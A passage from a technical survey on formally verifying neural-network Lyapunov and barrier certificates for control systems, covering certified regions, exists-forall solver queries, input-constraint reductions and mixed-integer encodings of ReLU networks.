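(V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in D) or V(x) ≥ ρ.

Then the set S of states in D with V(x) < ρ is forward invariant, and every trajectory that starts in it converges to the origin. A state in S fails the second alternative, so it satisfies the first. Its next state is therefore in D and has V ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) < ρ, so it is also in S. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so it tends to zero. Since V is zero only at the origin and D is closed and bounded, the state tends to the origin.

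In the example, ρ = 1.5 and κ = 0.1 satisfy the condition. From any state in S, the next value of x is at most 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, so the certified set again covers about 38% of the box.

Earlier methods first proved that V decreases on the whole box, then took the largest sublevel set of V inside it. Yang and colleagues argue that the first step is needlessly hard because it includes states outside that sublevel set, which the final guarantee doesn't cover. The second step also excludes states that could have been certified. For the system x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t in two variables, with V = |x|², the whole square [−1, 1]² is forward invariant, but the two-step method certifies only the unit disc, which is 79% of the square's area.

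They also point out that the two-step set may not be invariant, because V can be small again somewhere outside the box and a single step can land there. If the map g is continuous, this can happen only from pieces of the sublevel set that are disconnected from the piece containing the origin. The image of the piece containing the origin is connected, contains the origin and has V below the chosen level, so it cannot cross the box's boundary, where V is higher.

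*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* accounts for jumps by choosing the level using an outer set that contains every possible next state. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) requires the next state to be in the region as part of the decrease condition and adds a safety constraint on the current state, so one check covers both convergence and safety.

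### Choosing the box and the level

The shape of the sublevel sets limits how much of a box can be certified, especially in high dimensions. The *LyZNet* paper tests a system with ten variables on the box [−1, 1]¹⁰. A single quadratic function certifies a ball that fills 0.25% of the box. Five functions, each of two variables, certify a product of five discs that fills 30%, and ten functions of one variable certify almost the whole box. The box is forward invariant because the field points inward on every face. On the face x₁ = 1, for instance, dx₁/dt is at most −0.5. On the larger box [−10, 10]¹⁰, Liu and colleagues certify [−5, 5]¹⁰. No larger cube [−s, s]¹⁰ can be certified, because on the face x₁ = −s, dx₁/dt can be as low as 0.5s − 0.1s². This is negative when s > 5, so some trajectories leave the cube.

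A small training box also limits what can be certified. In the 2025 paper, Li and colleagues start with a small box, simulate trajectories and repeatedly enlarge the box to include the farthest states that converging trajectories visit. For a cart balancing a pole, their verified region was about 330 times as large as the best of the other methods they compared. They also changed how they chose the training samples, so the gain is not due to the larger box alone.

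Bisection can find the level, but every new level requires another full check. Li and colleagues instead adjust the levels during a single run. When the verifier finds a counterexample, they raise c₁ or lower c₂ just enough to exclude it. Boxes already verified don't need to be rechecked, because narrowing the band only weakens the condition they must satisfy.

### Barriers at the edge of the box

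A check of a barrier function can pass without proving anything if the box leaves out the points where the function is zero. The barrier from the running example, B(x) = x² − 2.25, is zero at x = ±1.5. If the solver searches only [−1, 1] for a state with B(x) = 0 and Ḃ(x) ≥ 0, it returns unsat for any dynamics, because B is never zero there. This includes dx/dt = x, whose trajectory from 0.5 reaches the unsafe state 2 after about 1.4 time units. On [−2.5, 2.5], the solver would find the counterexamples at ±1.5, where Ḃ = 4.5.

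The set of states in D with B(x) ≤ 0 must either stay clear of the faces or have an inward field wherever it touches them. The conditions for continuous time are

- Ḃ(x) < 0 or B(x) < 0 or B(x) > 0, for every x in D;
- f(x)·n < 0 or B(x) > 0, for every x on each face.

The proof is the same as for S₂, with B in place of V and a level of 0. In discrete time, every x in D must satisfy

(B(g(x)) ≤ 0 and g(x) is in D) or B(x) > 0.

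In the sign convention used here, the condition in Li and colleagues' tutorial is Ḃ(x) ≤ −αB(x) or B(x) > 0, for some α > 0. This allows B to rise inside the safe set, but the maximum allowed rate falls to zero as B approaches zero. The tutorial assumes that the box contains the whole set where B ≤ 0. Checking that B > 0 on every face doesn't confirm this, because separate pieces of the set may lie outside the box. However, the check shows that a trajectory cannot reach a face while B ≤ 0, so for the part of the set inside the box there is no need to check that the vector field points inward on the faces.

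Unsafe states outside the box need a separate proof. In the running example, every state with |x| ≥ 2 is unsafe, but a solver that checks [−2.5, 2.5] can confirm B > 0 only up to |x| = 2.5. The formula x² − 2.25 is obviously positive outside the box, but the sign of a neural network there is usually unknown. Instead of showing that B is positive outside the box, one can prove that no trajectory leaves it, in which case the sign of B out there doesn't matter.

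In the linear example, let B = x² + 8y² − 1.4 on the box [−1, 1]², and let the states with x ≥ 1.1 be unsafe. B is −0.19 at the unsafe state (1.1, 0), so it does not separate the safe states from the unsafe ones on the whole plane. But the vector field points into the box wherever the set B ≤ 0 meets a face, so no trajectory that starts in the box with B ≤ 0 can reach x = 1.1, even with the extra term beyond x = 1. The initial states must all lie in the box, because the proof does not cover trajectories that start outside it.

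### "Stable", "stable on D" and "region of attraction"

Proving that an equilibrium is stable doesn't establish which starting states converge to it. A check on a box around the origin is enough to prove stability if it leaves out no region around the origin, regardless of how trajectories behave near the box's faces.

"Stable on D" can mean either that the conditions hold on D or that every trajectory starting in D converges. With the extra term, the linear example is stable on D only in the first sense. "The region of attraction contains S" is clearer because it names the set of starting states. Liu and colleagues instead call the set of all states whose trajectories converge the domain of attraction, and any forward invariant subset of it a region of attraction.

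Forward invariance alone does not imply convergence. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, Li and colleagues (2025) formally verify the certificate only in the band between V = 0.2 and V = 0.20001. This proves that trajectories starting with V ≤ 0.2 keep V at or below 0.2, but not that they converge. The evidence for convergence is simulations and a search that found no counterexamples.

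These stability claims are all false if the target state is not an equilibrium. Li and colleagues found this error in the published code for *Neural Lyapunov Control*. The controller for the vehicle on a circular path has no bias, so it outputs zero steering at the target state, but the wheels must be turned to stay on the circle. They conclude that the convergence guarantee is unsound. A decrease condition proved outside an excluded ball doesn't require the target state to be an equilibrium, but it can show only that trajectories come near that state.

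### When a global claim is justified

To prove that every trajectory converges, V must be positive and decreasing at every state except the origin, and it must also be radially unbounded, which means that it grows without limit as the state moves away in any direction. This keeps every sublevel set bounded. The following system shows why it matters:

dx/dt = −6x/(1 + x²)² + 2y, dy/dt = −2(x + y)/(1 + x²)², with V = x²/(1 + x²) + y².

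The Lie derivative is −12x²/(1 + x²)⁴ − 4y²/(1 + x²)², which is negative everywhere except at the origin. But V stays below 1 along the whole x-axis, so the set V ≤ 1 is unbounded. No trajectory leaves the region where x > √2 and y(x − √2) ≥ 2, because the product y(x − √2) is increasing everywhere on the region's edge. The trajectory from (4, 1) starts in this region, so it never converges to the origin, even though V keeps decreasing along it.

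A network whose last hidden layer uses tanh has a bounded output, so it cannot be radially unbounded by itself. Yang and colleagues add a term to the network that grows with the distance from the equilibrium. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* multiplies a radially unbounded function by the exponential of a bounded network. Both designs make V radially unbounded, but neither guarantees that V decreases outside the box.

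Some systems have a structure that extends a check on a box to the whole space. In the original linear example, multiplying the state by s multiplies V̇ by s², so if V̇ is negative on the box, it is negative on the whole plane. Liu and colleagues' global proof for the pendulum is similar, because the cosine it bounds repeats with every turn. The *LyZNet* paper describes such global proofs as possible only "in rare situations".

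Another approach is to prove by hand that every trajectory enters the certified set. In the running example, the controller's output, 0.25 tanh(x), never exceeds 0.25 in magnitude. When |x| ≥ 1, the term −0.5x pulls the state towards the origin at a speed of at least 0.5, so |x| shrinks at a rate of at least 0.25. A trajectory that starts at x₀ outside [−1, 1] therefore enters the interval within 4(|x₀| − 1) time units, and the certificate proves convergence from there. The same argument works for a larger network with a bounded output, as long as the rest of the system pulls distant states back strongly enough to outweigh that output.

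## How is the check done when a suitable control input only has to exist?

The checks so far assume a closed loop, in which a controller determines the input at each state. A designer may instead want to know whether the system can be stabilized or kept safe, and choose the controller later. The verifier then has to prove that every state has at least one permitted input that satisfies the derivative condition. This is harder because a counterexample is a state at which every permitted input fails.

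### Control functions and their quantifiers

Most of this work assumes a control-affine system, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The vector f(x) gives the motion without any input, the matrix g(x) gives the effect of each input, and u must lie in a set U of admissible inputs. Along this system,

V̇(x, u) = a(x) + b(x)·u, where a = ∇V·f and b = ∇V·g.

A control Lyapunov function is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and every other state in the region D has some u in U with V̇(x, u) < 0. A control barrier function separates the initial states from the unsafe ones as before, and every state with B(x) = 0 has some u in U with Ḃ(x, u) < 0. Leaving out the equilibrium, the decrease condition takes three forms:

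- checking a fixed controller π: for all x, V̇(x, π(x)) < 0;
- checking a control function: for all x there is a u in U with V̇(x, u) < 0;
- synthesis: there are parameters p such that for all x there is a u in U with V̇ₚ(x, u) < 0.

For a fixed controller, the negation is the usual search for a single state. For a control function, it still contains a "for all":

there is an x such that for all u in U, V̇(x, u) ≥ 0.

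This is an exists-forall query. A disturbance would add another "for all" to the original condition, because the input must work for every possible disturbance.

The search for a counterexample should not treat u as one more variable, because a pair of x and u with V̇ ≥ 0 shows only that one particular input fails at that x. Reversing the sign of the first term in the running example gives dx/dt = 0.5x + u, with |u| ≤ 1 and V = x². Then V̇ = x² + 2xu, and the input that pushes hardest towards the origin makes this x² − 2|x|, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 2. So V is a control Lyapunov function on [−1, 1], but a search over both x and u for V̇ ≥ 0 still returns pairs such as x = 0.5 and u = 0.

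### Fixing the controller first

Substituting u = π(x) removes the inner quantifier without adding variables, but the check can then reject a valid function. With the running example's controller, u = 0.25 tanh(x), the new system has V̇ = x² + 0.5x tanh(x), which is positive for every x ≠ 0. The same V passes with u = −x, which gives V̇ = −x².

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, found such a rejection for an aircraft avoiding a tree trunk. Given the nominal controller, dReal reported a counterexample for a valid barrier network with 32 ReLU units. The counterexample was due only to the controller, which makes B rise at a rate of 1.30 at the reported state, in the sign convention used here. With zero input, B falls there at a rate of 0.0095.

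One can also search for an explicit controller during the proof. *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints* (Dai and Permenter, 2022) compares this with proving directly that a suitable input exists. Both approaches use sum-of-squares optimization, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. For a quadrotor with 13 state variables, each optimization without an explicit controller took about 615 seconds. Searching for a linear controller took 11 seconds and for a cubic one 1,540 seconds, while searching for a fifth-degree one exhausted 128 GB of memory. Searching for a simple controller can therefore be much faster, but it may certify a smaller set. In a two-variable example with the same V, proving existence certified a larger sublevel set than any of the polynomial controllers tried.

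### The best input is at a corner

Suppose U is a convex polytope with corners u¹, …, u^N. For a control-affine system, some u in U has V̇(x, u) < 0 if and only if one of the corners does.

One direction is immediate, since the corners belong to U. For the other, write u as λ₁u¹ + … + λ_N u^N, where the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. Since V̇ is affine in u,

V̇(x, u) = λ₁V̇(x, u¹) + … + λ_N V̇(x, u^N).

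A weighted average is never below its smallest term. If the left side is negative, V̇ must therefore be negative at some corner.

The minimum of N explicit terms must now be negative at every x ≠ 0. A counterexample is a nonzero state where all N terms are at least zero, so the query contains no "for all". In the example, the corners are −1 and 1, and the query consists of x² − 2x ≥ 0 and x² + 2x ≥ 0. On [−1, 1], only x = 0 satisfies both, so there is no counterexample. The proof requires only that V has a gradient, so V can be a neural network. With a barrier h = −B, as in Li and colleagues' tutorial, the derivative has to be large enough instead of small enough, and the minimum over the corners becomes a maximum.

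The number of corners can grow quickly. If each of m inputs has its own upper and lower limit, U is a box with 2^m corners, which is 16 for the four rotors of a quadrotor and over a million for 20 inputs. For a box, however, the corners need not be listed, because each input can be optimized separately:

min over U of V̇(x, u) = a(x) + Σⱼ min(bⱼ(x)lⱼ, bⱼ(x)rⱼ),

where lⱼ and rⱼ are the limits on input j. This sum has only m terms. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, split the inputs in this way. Their two benchmarks with control inputs took 5.86 seconds and 2,147 seconds, and the slower one required about three million regions.

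If the limit is on the length of the input vector, ‖u‖ ≤ r, the best input points directly against b(x), and the condition becomes

a(x) < r‖b(x)‖.

This adds a single term for any number of inputs, but the term contains a square root and has a kink where b(x) = 0. If the inputs have no limits, the only possible counterexamples are states where b(x) = 0 and a(x) ≥ 0. In the example, V = x² would then pass on the whole real line, even though no input with |u| ≤ 1 can stop the state from growing once |x| > 2.

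The corner argument fails when the dynamics are not affine in u. For dx/dt = 0.5x − x(1 − u²) with u in [−1, 1] and V = x², both corners give V̇ = x², but u = 0 gives V̇ = −x². A corner that works still proves that a suitable input exists, but failure at every corner does not rule one out. Discrete time usually has the same problem, because V(g(x, u)) is a nonlinear function of u even when the map g is affine. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) samples inputs at the vertices of each simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) in the state space. Between the vertices, it interpolates the inputs with the same weights as the states and adds a bound on the interpolation error.

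### Two conditions on the same input

A designer often wants one input that both lowers V and keeps the state safe. Checking only the corners of the input range is then too strict, because it can miss an input that meets both conditions. For example, if u ranges from −1 to 1 and the conditions require u < 0.5 and u > −0.5, neither corner satisfies both, but u = 0 does.

Farkas' lemma handles this case. By this lemma, either a system of linear inequalities has a solution or a set of multipliers proves that it has none. In the strict form, Au < d has a solution u if and only if λᵀd > 0 for every nonnegative vector λ whose entries sum to 1 and that satisfies λᵀA = 0. The "only if" part follows from adding the inequalities with weights λ, which gives 0 < λᵀd. For example, adding u < −0.5 and −u < −0.5 with weights of one half gives 0 < −0.5, so no u satisfies both.

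At a fixed state, the conditions on V̇ and Ḃ and the limits on the inputs are all linear in u. The lemma therefore lets us replace "for all x there is a u" with a condition "for all x and all λ", which a solver can check by searching for an x and λ that violate it. The multipliers λ are nonnegative and sum to 1, so each lies between 0 and 1, which gives dReal the bounded ranges it needs. However, they also enlarge the search space. With limits on each of m inputs, there are 2m + 2 multipliers and m + 1 equations linking them. For 20 inputs, this adds 42 variables, which is far fewer than the roughly one million corners of the input box but still many for a solver that splits boxes.

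Liu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls*, measured both kinds of check with dReal:

| System | States | Inputs | Barrier alone, closed form | Both conditions, multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy example | 2 | 1 | 0.07 s | 166 s |
| Power converter | 3 | 2 | 0.05 s | 75 s |

The extra variables may not explain the whole difference, because the joint check also covers a band of states inside the safe set's boundary. Neither example uses a neural network. V is quadratic, and the barrier is a smooth maximum of the safety constraints.

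Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to a single barrier condition when linear inequalities define U. The number of multipliers then depends on the number of faces of U instead of the number of corners. Their method also covers points where a ReLU barrier has a kink and the same input may have to satisfy the condition on two linear pieces.

### Solving the exists-forall query directly

The solver of Kong and colleagues accepts formulas with an inner "for all" and doesn't require the dynamics to be affine in u. It keeps the pruning and splitting of boxes, but adds a way to prune with the quantified condition. For the query "there is an x such that for all u, V̇(x, u) ≥ 0", it works on a box of states as follows:

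1. Search for a state x in the box and an input u with V̇(x, u) ≤ −ε, using a tolerance δ′.
2. If the search finds a pair, keep its u and cut away the states in the box where this u gives V̇(x, u) < 0.
3. Repeat until no such pair remains, the box is empty or it stops shrinking. If it stops shrinking, split it.

A state solves the query only if every input, including the one just found, fails to lower V there, so step 2 never removes a solution. If every box becomes empty, the answer is unsat, which proves that each state in the region has an input that lowers V.

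The pairs found in step 1 are counterexamples to the inner "for all", and the solver's speed depends on how many states each one rules out. In the example dx/dt = 0.5x + u, if the box is x in [0.5, 1.5] and the search finds u = −0.5, the remaining states must satisfy x² − x ≥ 0, so the box shrinks only to [1, 1.5]. Kong and colleagues therefore run a local optimizer that moves the input towards a larger violation. Here it would reach u = −1, which leaves only states with x² − 2x ≥ 0. The box contains no such states, so this part of the region is finished. The local optimizer made the solver faster on 21 of their 24 global optimization problems, once by a factor of about 250, and slower on the other three.

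Delta-completeness requires δ′ < ε < δ, where δ is the tolerance of the whole query. As in the stricter query for confirming a violation, δ′ < ε ensures that an input found in step 1 lowers V at that state. If step 1 finds none, V̇ is above −ε for every state in the box and every input. Since ε < δ, the weakened query then holds and delta-sat is correct. Without δ′ < ε, the solver could pick an input that doesn't lower V, and pruning with it would remove nothing. The solver could then keep splitting until the box is tiny and return delta-sat, even though the box contains no solution of the weakened formula. In the experiments, ε was 0.99δ and δ′ was 0.98δ.

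Synthesis must also find the parameters p, so the condition becomes "there are parameters p such that for all x there is a u". The corner reduction replaces "there is a u" with a list of alternatives joined by "or", which leaves an exists-forall formula. For systems that switch between finitely many modes, *Counter-Example Guided Synthesis of Control Lyapunov Functions for Switched Systems* (2015) proposes coefficients, searches for a violation and uses it to constrain the next proposal. Kong and colleagues instead prune whole boxes of coefficients without proposing individual candidates.

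Their two control experiments contain no control input. They search for the three coefficients of a quadratic Lyapunov function with δ = 0.05, at distances between 0.1 and 1 from the origin. For a damped pendulum, the solver took 44.184 seconds and returned

V = 35.6870x₁² + 40.6843x₁x₂ + 84.3906x₂².

The formula required 50V > 0.5 and 50V̇ < −0.5. These margins exceed δ, so delta-sat still proves that V > 0 and V̇ < 0. But the formula also defined the region by constraints on x₁² + x₂², which δ relaxes too, so the proof covers only states at distances of about 0.25 to 0.97 from the origin. A direct calculation shows that V̇ is negative at every nonzero state within distance 1.

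The other system, the damped Mathieu equation, is dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ − (2 + sin t)x₁. The solver took 26.533 seconds and returned

V = 90.2849x₁² + 54.6950x₁x₂ + 50.5376x₂².

This formula had no margin, so a delta-sat result alone does not rule out a slight increase in V. The formula also covered only times from 0.1 to 1. At t = π/2, where sin t = 1, V rises at a rate of about 0.87 in the state (0.4, −0.765), so this V does not prove stability for all time.

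### From existence to a working controller

A proof that an input exists at every state does not specify how to choose it. Vertovec and colleagues define their guarantee in terms of a measurable control signal, which is an input over time that may jump arbitrarily often. The corner inputs in the example switch from −1 to 1 at the origin. If a digital controller holds its input for 0.1 time units, then from x = 0.01 the input −1 moves the state to about −0.092, nine times as far from the origin.

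When U is convex and the system is control-affine, the strict condition allows a continuous controller away from the equilibrium. An input that works at one state also works at nearby states, and an average of inputs that work at the same state works there too, so one can blend such inputs continuously from state to state. The controller may have to be discontinuous at the equilibrium. For dx/dt = x + 2|x|u with |u| ≤ 1 and V = x², the input must be below −0.5 for every x > 0 and above 0.5 for every x < 0, so it jumps at x = 0.

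Explicit formulas can supply the controller. Liu combines a compatible pair V and B into one function and then applies a "universal formula", due to Yuandan Lin and Eduardo Sontag for limits on the length of u and to Horacio Leyva and colleagues for boxes. For dx/dt = 0.5x + u, Lin and Sontag's formula gives approximately

u = −2.56x/(1 + √(1 + 4x²)).

This is continuous, stays within the limits for |x| < 2 and makes V̇ negative at every nonzero state in that range. A delta-complete solver still fails at the origin, so Liu treats a small sublevel set separately with a linear controller u = Kx that stays within the input limits there.

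Many controllers instead solve a small optimization problem while the system runs. For an inverted pendulum, Dai and Permenter choose the torque with the smallest square that satisfies V̇ ≤ −κV and stays within ±4.6 newton-metres. Their certificate ensures that such a torque exists throughout the certified set, but only for the same V, κ and limits. Adding a safety constraint can leave no solution even if V and B have each been proved valid separately, so Liu checks them jointly. If the dynamics are not affine in u, the optimization may also be non-convex. As Li and colleagues note, gradient descent typically finds only a local minimum, so it can miss an input that the proof shows exists.

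A fixed-policy check avoids these gaps if the deployed controller is exactly the function in the proof. But the result covers only that function, so retraining the controller or rounding its weights requires a new check. A control Lyapunov or barrier function remains valid for any controller that satisfies its condition.

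## How is a ReLU certificate turned into a mixed-integer program?

Linear constraints can describe a ReLU network exactly, with one on/off variable for each unit. If the controller, the dynamics and the candidate Lyapunov function can all be described this way, the largest violation of a Lyapunov condition is the optimum of a mixed-integer program. The candidate passes if that optimum is not positive. However, the usual solvers compute in floating point, so their answers are approximate.

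### One binary variable per unit

Let a be the input of a ReLU, with known bounds l ≤ a ≤ u, where l < 0 < u. The equation z = max(0, a) is equivalent to four inequalities and a variable d that must be 0 or 1:

- z ≥ 0;
- z ≥ a;
- z ≤ ud;
- z ≤ a − l(1 − d).

If d = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ a, so z = a, and z ≥ 0 then requires a ≥ 0. If d = 0, the third inequality becomes z ≤ 0, so z = 0, and z ≥ a then requires a ≤ 0. In each case, the remaining inequality follows from the bounds on a. At a = 0, both values of d give z = 0. A unit with l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0 never switches, so it needs no binary variable.

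This is the "big-M" encoding, named after the large constant M people use when they have no better bounds. For a network, the same four inequalities apply to each unit, where a is the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus the bias. Fixing all the binary variables selects one activation region, so m units give up to 2^m combinations.

An error in these constraints could make every candidate pass. In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022) give the encoding correctly for one unit but swap the two bounds in the formula for a whole network. As written, that formula has no solution if any unit can switch, so a solver would never find a counterexample. Their software evidently uses the correct version, since it returns specific states.

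### Where the bounds come from

Interval arithmetic gives bounds layer by layer, starting from the box of states. Suppose x is in [−1, 1] and a unit in the second layer receives ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each term lies in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives [0, 2], although the sum is |x| and never exceeds 1.

A linear program can do better. It lets d take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the last two inequalities into a single one:

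z ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

This upper bound is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). For the two first-layer units it gives ReLU(x) ≤ (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these inequalities gives ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ 1, which is the exact bound.

Loose bounds slow the solver because they weaken the relaxation it uses to rule out parts of the search. When a ReLU's input a is 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxed output can be as high as 0.5 if the bounds on a are ±1, and 50 if they are ±100. Tighter bounds reduce this gap but take longer to compute.

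### The whole discrete-time check

The program for the decrease condition chains four pieces together: the controller u = π(x), the next state x′ = g(x, u), and the candidate at both states, V(x) and V(x′). V's units therefore need two sets of binary variables. The solver maximizes

V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)

over the box. In continuous time the program would need the gradient of V, which jumps between activation regions.

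A small example is x′ = 0.5x on [−1, 1], with V(x) = |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and κ = 0.1. The program has the variables

z₁ = ReLU(x), z₂ = ReLU(−x), w₁ = ReLU(x′), w₂ = ReLU(−x′),

and maximizes w₁ + w₂ − 0.9(z₁ + z₂). By hand, this equals 0.5|x| − 0.9|x| = −0.4|x|, so the maximum is exactly 0, at the origin.

The solver reaches the same result by branch-and-cut. It first lets all four binary variables take fractional values. Since x′ lies in [−0.5, 0.5], the relaxed constraints allow w₁ + w₂ to be as large as 0.5 even at x = 0, so the relaxed maximum is 0.5, which is an upper bound on the true maximum. The solver then sets the binary variable of w₁ to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, which lowers the bound to 0.25 in both. Fixing the variable of w₂ as well lowers the bound to 0 in all four branches. Since x = 0 attains the value 0, this is the global maximum, and the solver finds it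 without branching on the variables of z₁ or z₂. With bounds of ±100 on x′, the first upper bound would have been 100.

On larger problems, the solver discards a branch once its upper bound is no higher than the best value found so far. It also adds "cuts", linear inequalities that exclude the fractional solution but keep every whole-number solution. In the worst case it still has to visit every combination of the binary variables.

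### An optimum of exactly zero

The maximum cannot be negative, because the origin is in the box and V is zero there before and after the step. A valid candidate therefore has a maximum of exactly 0, which a floating-point solver cannot distinguish from a tiny positive number. In practice, the user accepts any value below a threshold such as 10⁻⁶.

A candidate can pass the threshold even if the equilibrium is unstable. Consider x′ = 0.5x + clamp(x, −ε, ε), where clamp limits x to [−ε, ε] and ε = 10⁻⁶. With the same V, the largest violation is 0.6ε = 6 × 10⁻⁷, so the candidate passes. But nonzero states with |x| ≤ ε grow by half at each step until they exceed ε, then converge to ±2 × 10⁻⁶. By the earlier bound e/κ, a true violation of at most 10⁻⁶ proves only that |x| ends up at or below 10⁻⁵.

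For piecewise affine systems, the solver can exclude a small ball around the origin without losing the proof inside it. If the ball touches only the affine pieces that meet at the origin, the violation inside it is proportional to the distance from the origin along each ray. A negative maximum outside the ball and on its surface therefore also proves the condition inside. In the first example, excluding |x| < 0.1 changes the maximum from 0 to −0.04, which is far larger in magnitude than any rounding error. In the clamped system, the ball's radius could be at most 10⁻⁶.

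### Training controllers for a pendulum and two quadrotors

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) made the best-known early use of this check on learned controllers in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*. They trained a controller and a Lyapunov function for an inverted pendulum and for two- and three-dimensional models of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The equations of motion are not piecewise affine, so the researchers simulated each system from many states and inputs and fitted a third network to the results. All three networks use leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of zero slope for negative inputs and, like ReLU, needs one binary variable per unit. A constant correction makes the target state an exact equilibrium of the fitted model.

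With the target at the origin, the candidate is

V(x) = φ(x) − φ(0) + |Rx|₁,

where φ is the network and |Rx|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Rx. The matrix R has full column rank, so this sum is positive except at the origin. The extra term is needed because the origin usually lies inside a single affine piece of φ, and a nonconstant affine function that is zero there is negative on one side. Mixed-integer programs cannot express strict inequalities, so the positivity check requires V(x) ≥ ε₁|Rx|₁ for some ε₁ between 0 and 1. Dai and colleagues prove that this excludes no useful candidates, since any positive piecewise affine function satisfies it after scaling. A third program finds the smallest value of V on the boundary of the box, which sets the level of the certified sublevel set.

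In the table below, the sizes are units per hidden layer, and the last column counts V's units twice.

| System | State variables | Dynamics network | Controller | V | Hidden units in the decrease check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 8, 4, 4 | 46 |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 7, 7 | 6, 4 | 10, 10, 4 | 72 |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 10, 10 | 16, 8 | 16, 12, 8 | 116 |

They compared two ways to train the network. The first adds counterexamples to the samples, as in earlier work. The second uses the optimum of the mixed-integer program as the loss. Once the binary variables are fixed at their optimal values, the optimum is an explicit formula in the network's weights, so training can follow its gradient to reduce the worst violation. On small boxes, the first method took 8.4 seconds on average for the pendulum and 948 seconds for the 2D quadrotor, leaving out two runs that timed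 out. It had not finished the 3D quadrotor after five days. The second method took 224 seconds, 1,005 seconds and 65.7 hours on the same three systems, respectively. Larger boxes took up to three hours for the pendulum and a day for the 2D quadrotor.

The proof covers the fitted dynamics, not the original equations. The fit's mean squared error was around 10⁻⁶ for the pendulum and the 2D quadrotor but 10⁻⁴ for the 3D quadrotor, where a more accurate network would have been too large for the solver. V sometimes rose in simulations of the 3D quadrotor with the original equations, although it always decreased with the fitted dynamics. The quadrotor still reached its target every time.

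Dai and colleagues compare this with an LQR controller, whose Lyapunov function can also rise under the true dynamics. The comparison is only partly right, because a linearization still proves stability close to the equilibrium, while a fitted network can have the wrong slope there and so gives no such guarantee. The network's mean squared error does not provide one either, because it is an average over samples and the proof needs a bound on the error at every state.

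### Quadratic functions for piecewise affine systems

No fitting is needed if the system is already piecewise affine. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) encodes such a system with one binary variable per mode, exactly one of which equals 1. The controller is a ReLU network, but the Lyapunov function is V = xᵀPx, so the change in V is quadratic and the check becomes a mixed-integer quadratic program. This program is nonconvex and can have local maxima that are not global, even with the binary variables relaxed. The solver, Gurobi, therefore has to split the ranges of continuous variables as well as branching on the binary ones.

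Each counterexample gives a linear inequality that every valid matrix P must satisfy. The learner picks the next P near the centre of the set of matrices that satisfy every inequality so far. This search is guaranteed to end if the set of valid matrices contains a ball, whereas neural-network training usually has no such guarantee.

The check excludes a ball around the origin small enough that the closed loop inside it is linear, x′ = Ax. If every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1, the linear system converges to the origin. In the first example, a two-variable system with a controller of three layers of ten units, the eigenvalues have magnitude 0.54. Trajectories also stay inside the ball, because the absolute values in each row of the published A add up to less than 0.87, so the largest coordinate in absolute value shrinks at every step. The eigenvalue condition alone would allow a trajectory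 to leave the ball for a few steps.

For this example, the search took ten rounds and 9.8 seconds of solver time. The final optimum was −7.083 × 10⁻⁷, at a state on the surface of the ball, whose radius, measured by the largest coordinate, is 0.0172. The margin is smaller than Gurobi's default tolerance, so the negative sign is weak evidence by itself, but a direct calculation supports it. In the linear region, V changes by xᵀ(AᵀPA − P)x per step. For the published A and P, the matrix AᵀPA − P is negative definite, so V decreases at every nonzero state in that region.

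The second example was a pendulum that can hit an elastic wall. Its controller had two layers of 20 units. A quadratic V again took about ten seconds. A piecewise quadratic V, which also depends on the next state, took 124 seconds but covered a larger region. The pendulum's equations were linearized first, so the result holds for the linearized model.

### Comparison with a stable controller

Schwan and colleagues avoid learning a Lyapunov function by comparing the network with a baseline controller that is known to be stable but slow to compute. The baseline is model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimization problem at every time step. The network imitates MPC with less computation. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, the MPC input, like the output of a ReLU network, is a piecewise affine function of the state. The optimality conditions of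 the MPC problem need one binary variable per inequality, so both controllers fit into one mixed-integer program that maximizes the difference between their outputs.

They tested this on a power converter with two state variables and a network with two hidden layers of 50 units. The baseline tolerates any input disturbance up to 0.1, and the largest difference the solver found between the network and the baseline was 0.073. The network therefore behaves like the baseline with a tolerable disturbance, and the state converges to a small invariant set. Inside that set, a linear controller takes over and brings the state to the equilibrium.

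A second method uses the optimal cost of the MPC problem as the Lyapunov function and checks its decrease with a nonconvex quadratic program. It verified another controller for the converter, even though that controller differed from its baseline by up to 0.24. The method doesn't need a baseline that tolerates disturbances, but the certified region is harder to determine, and the inner estimate of it was very conservative.

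### Nonlinear dynamics and smooth activations

Sine and tanh have no exact encoding of this kind. A sound check can instead bound them above and below with piecewise linear functions and allow any value in between. Wu and colleagues do this for the dynamics because they think real systems are rarely given as neural networks.

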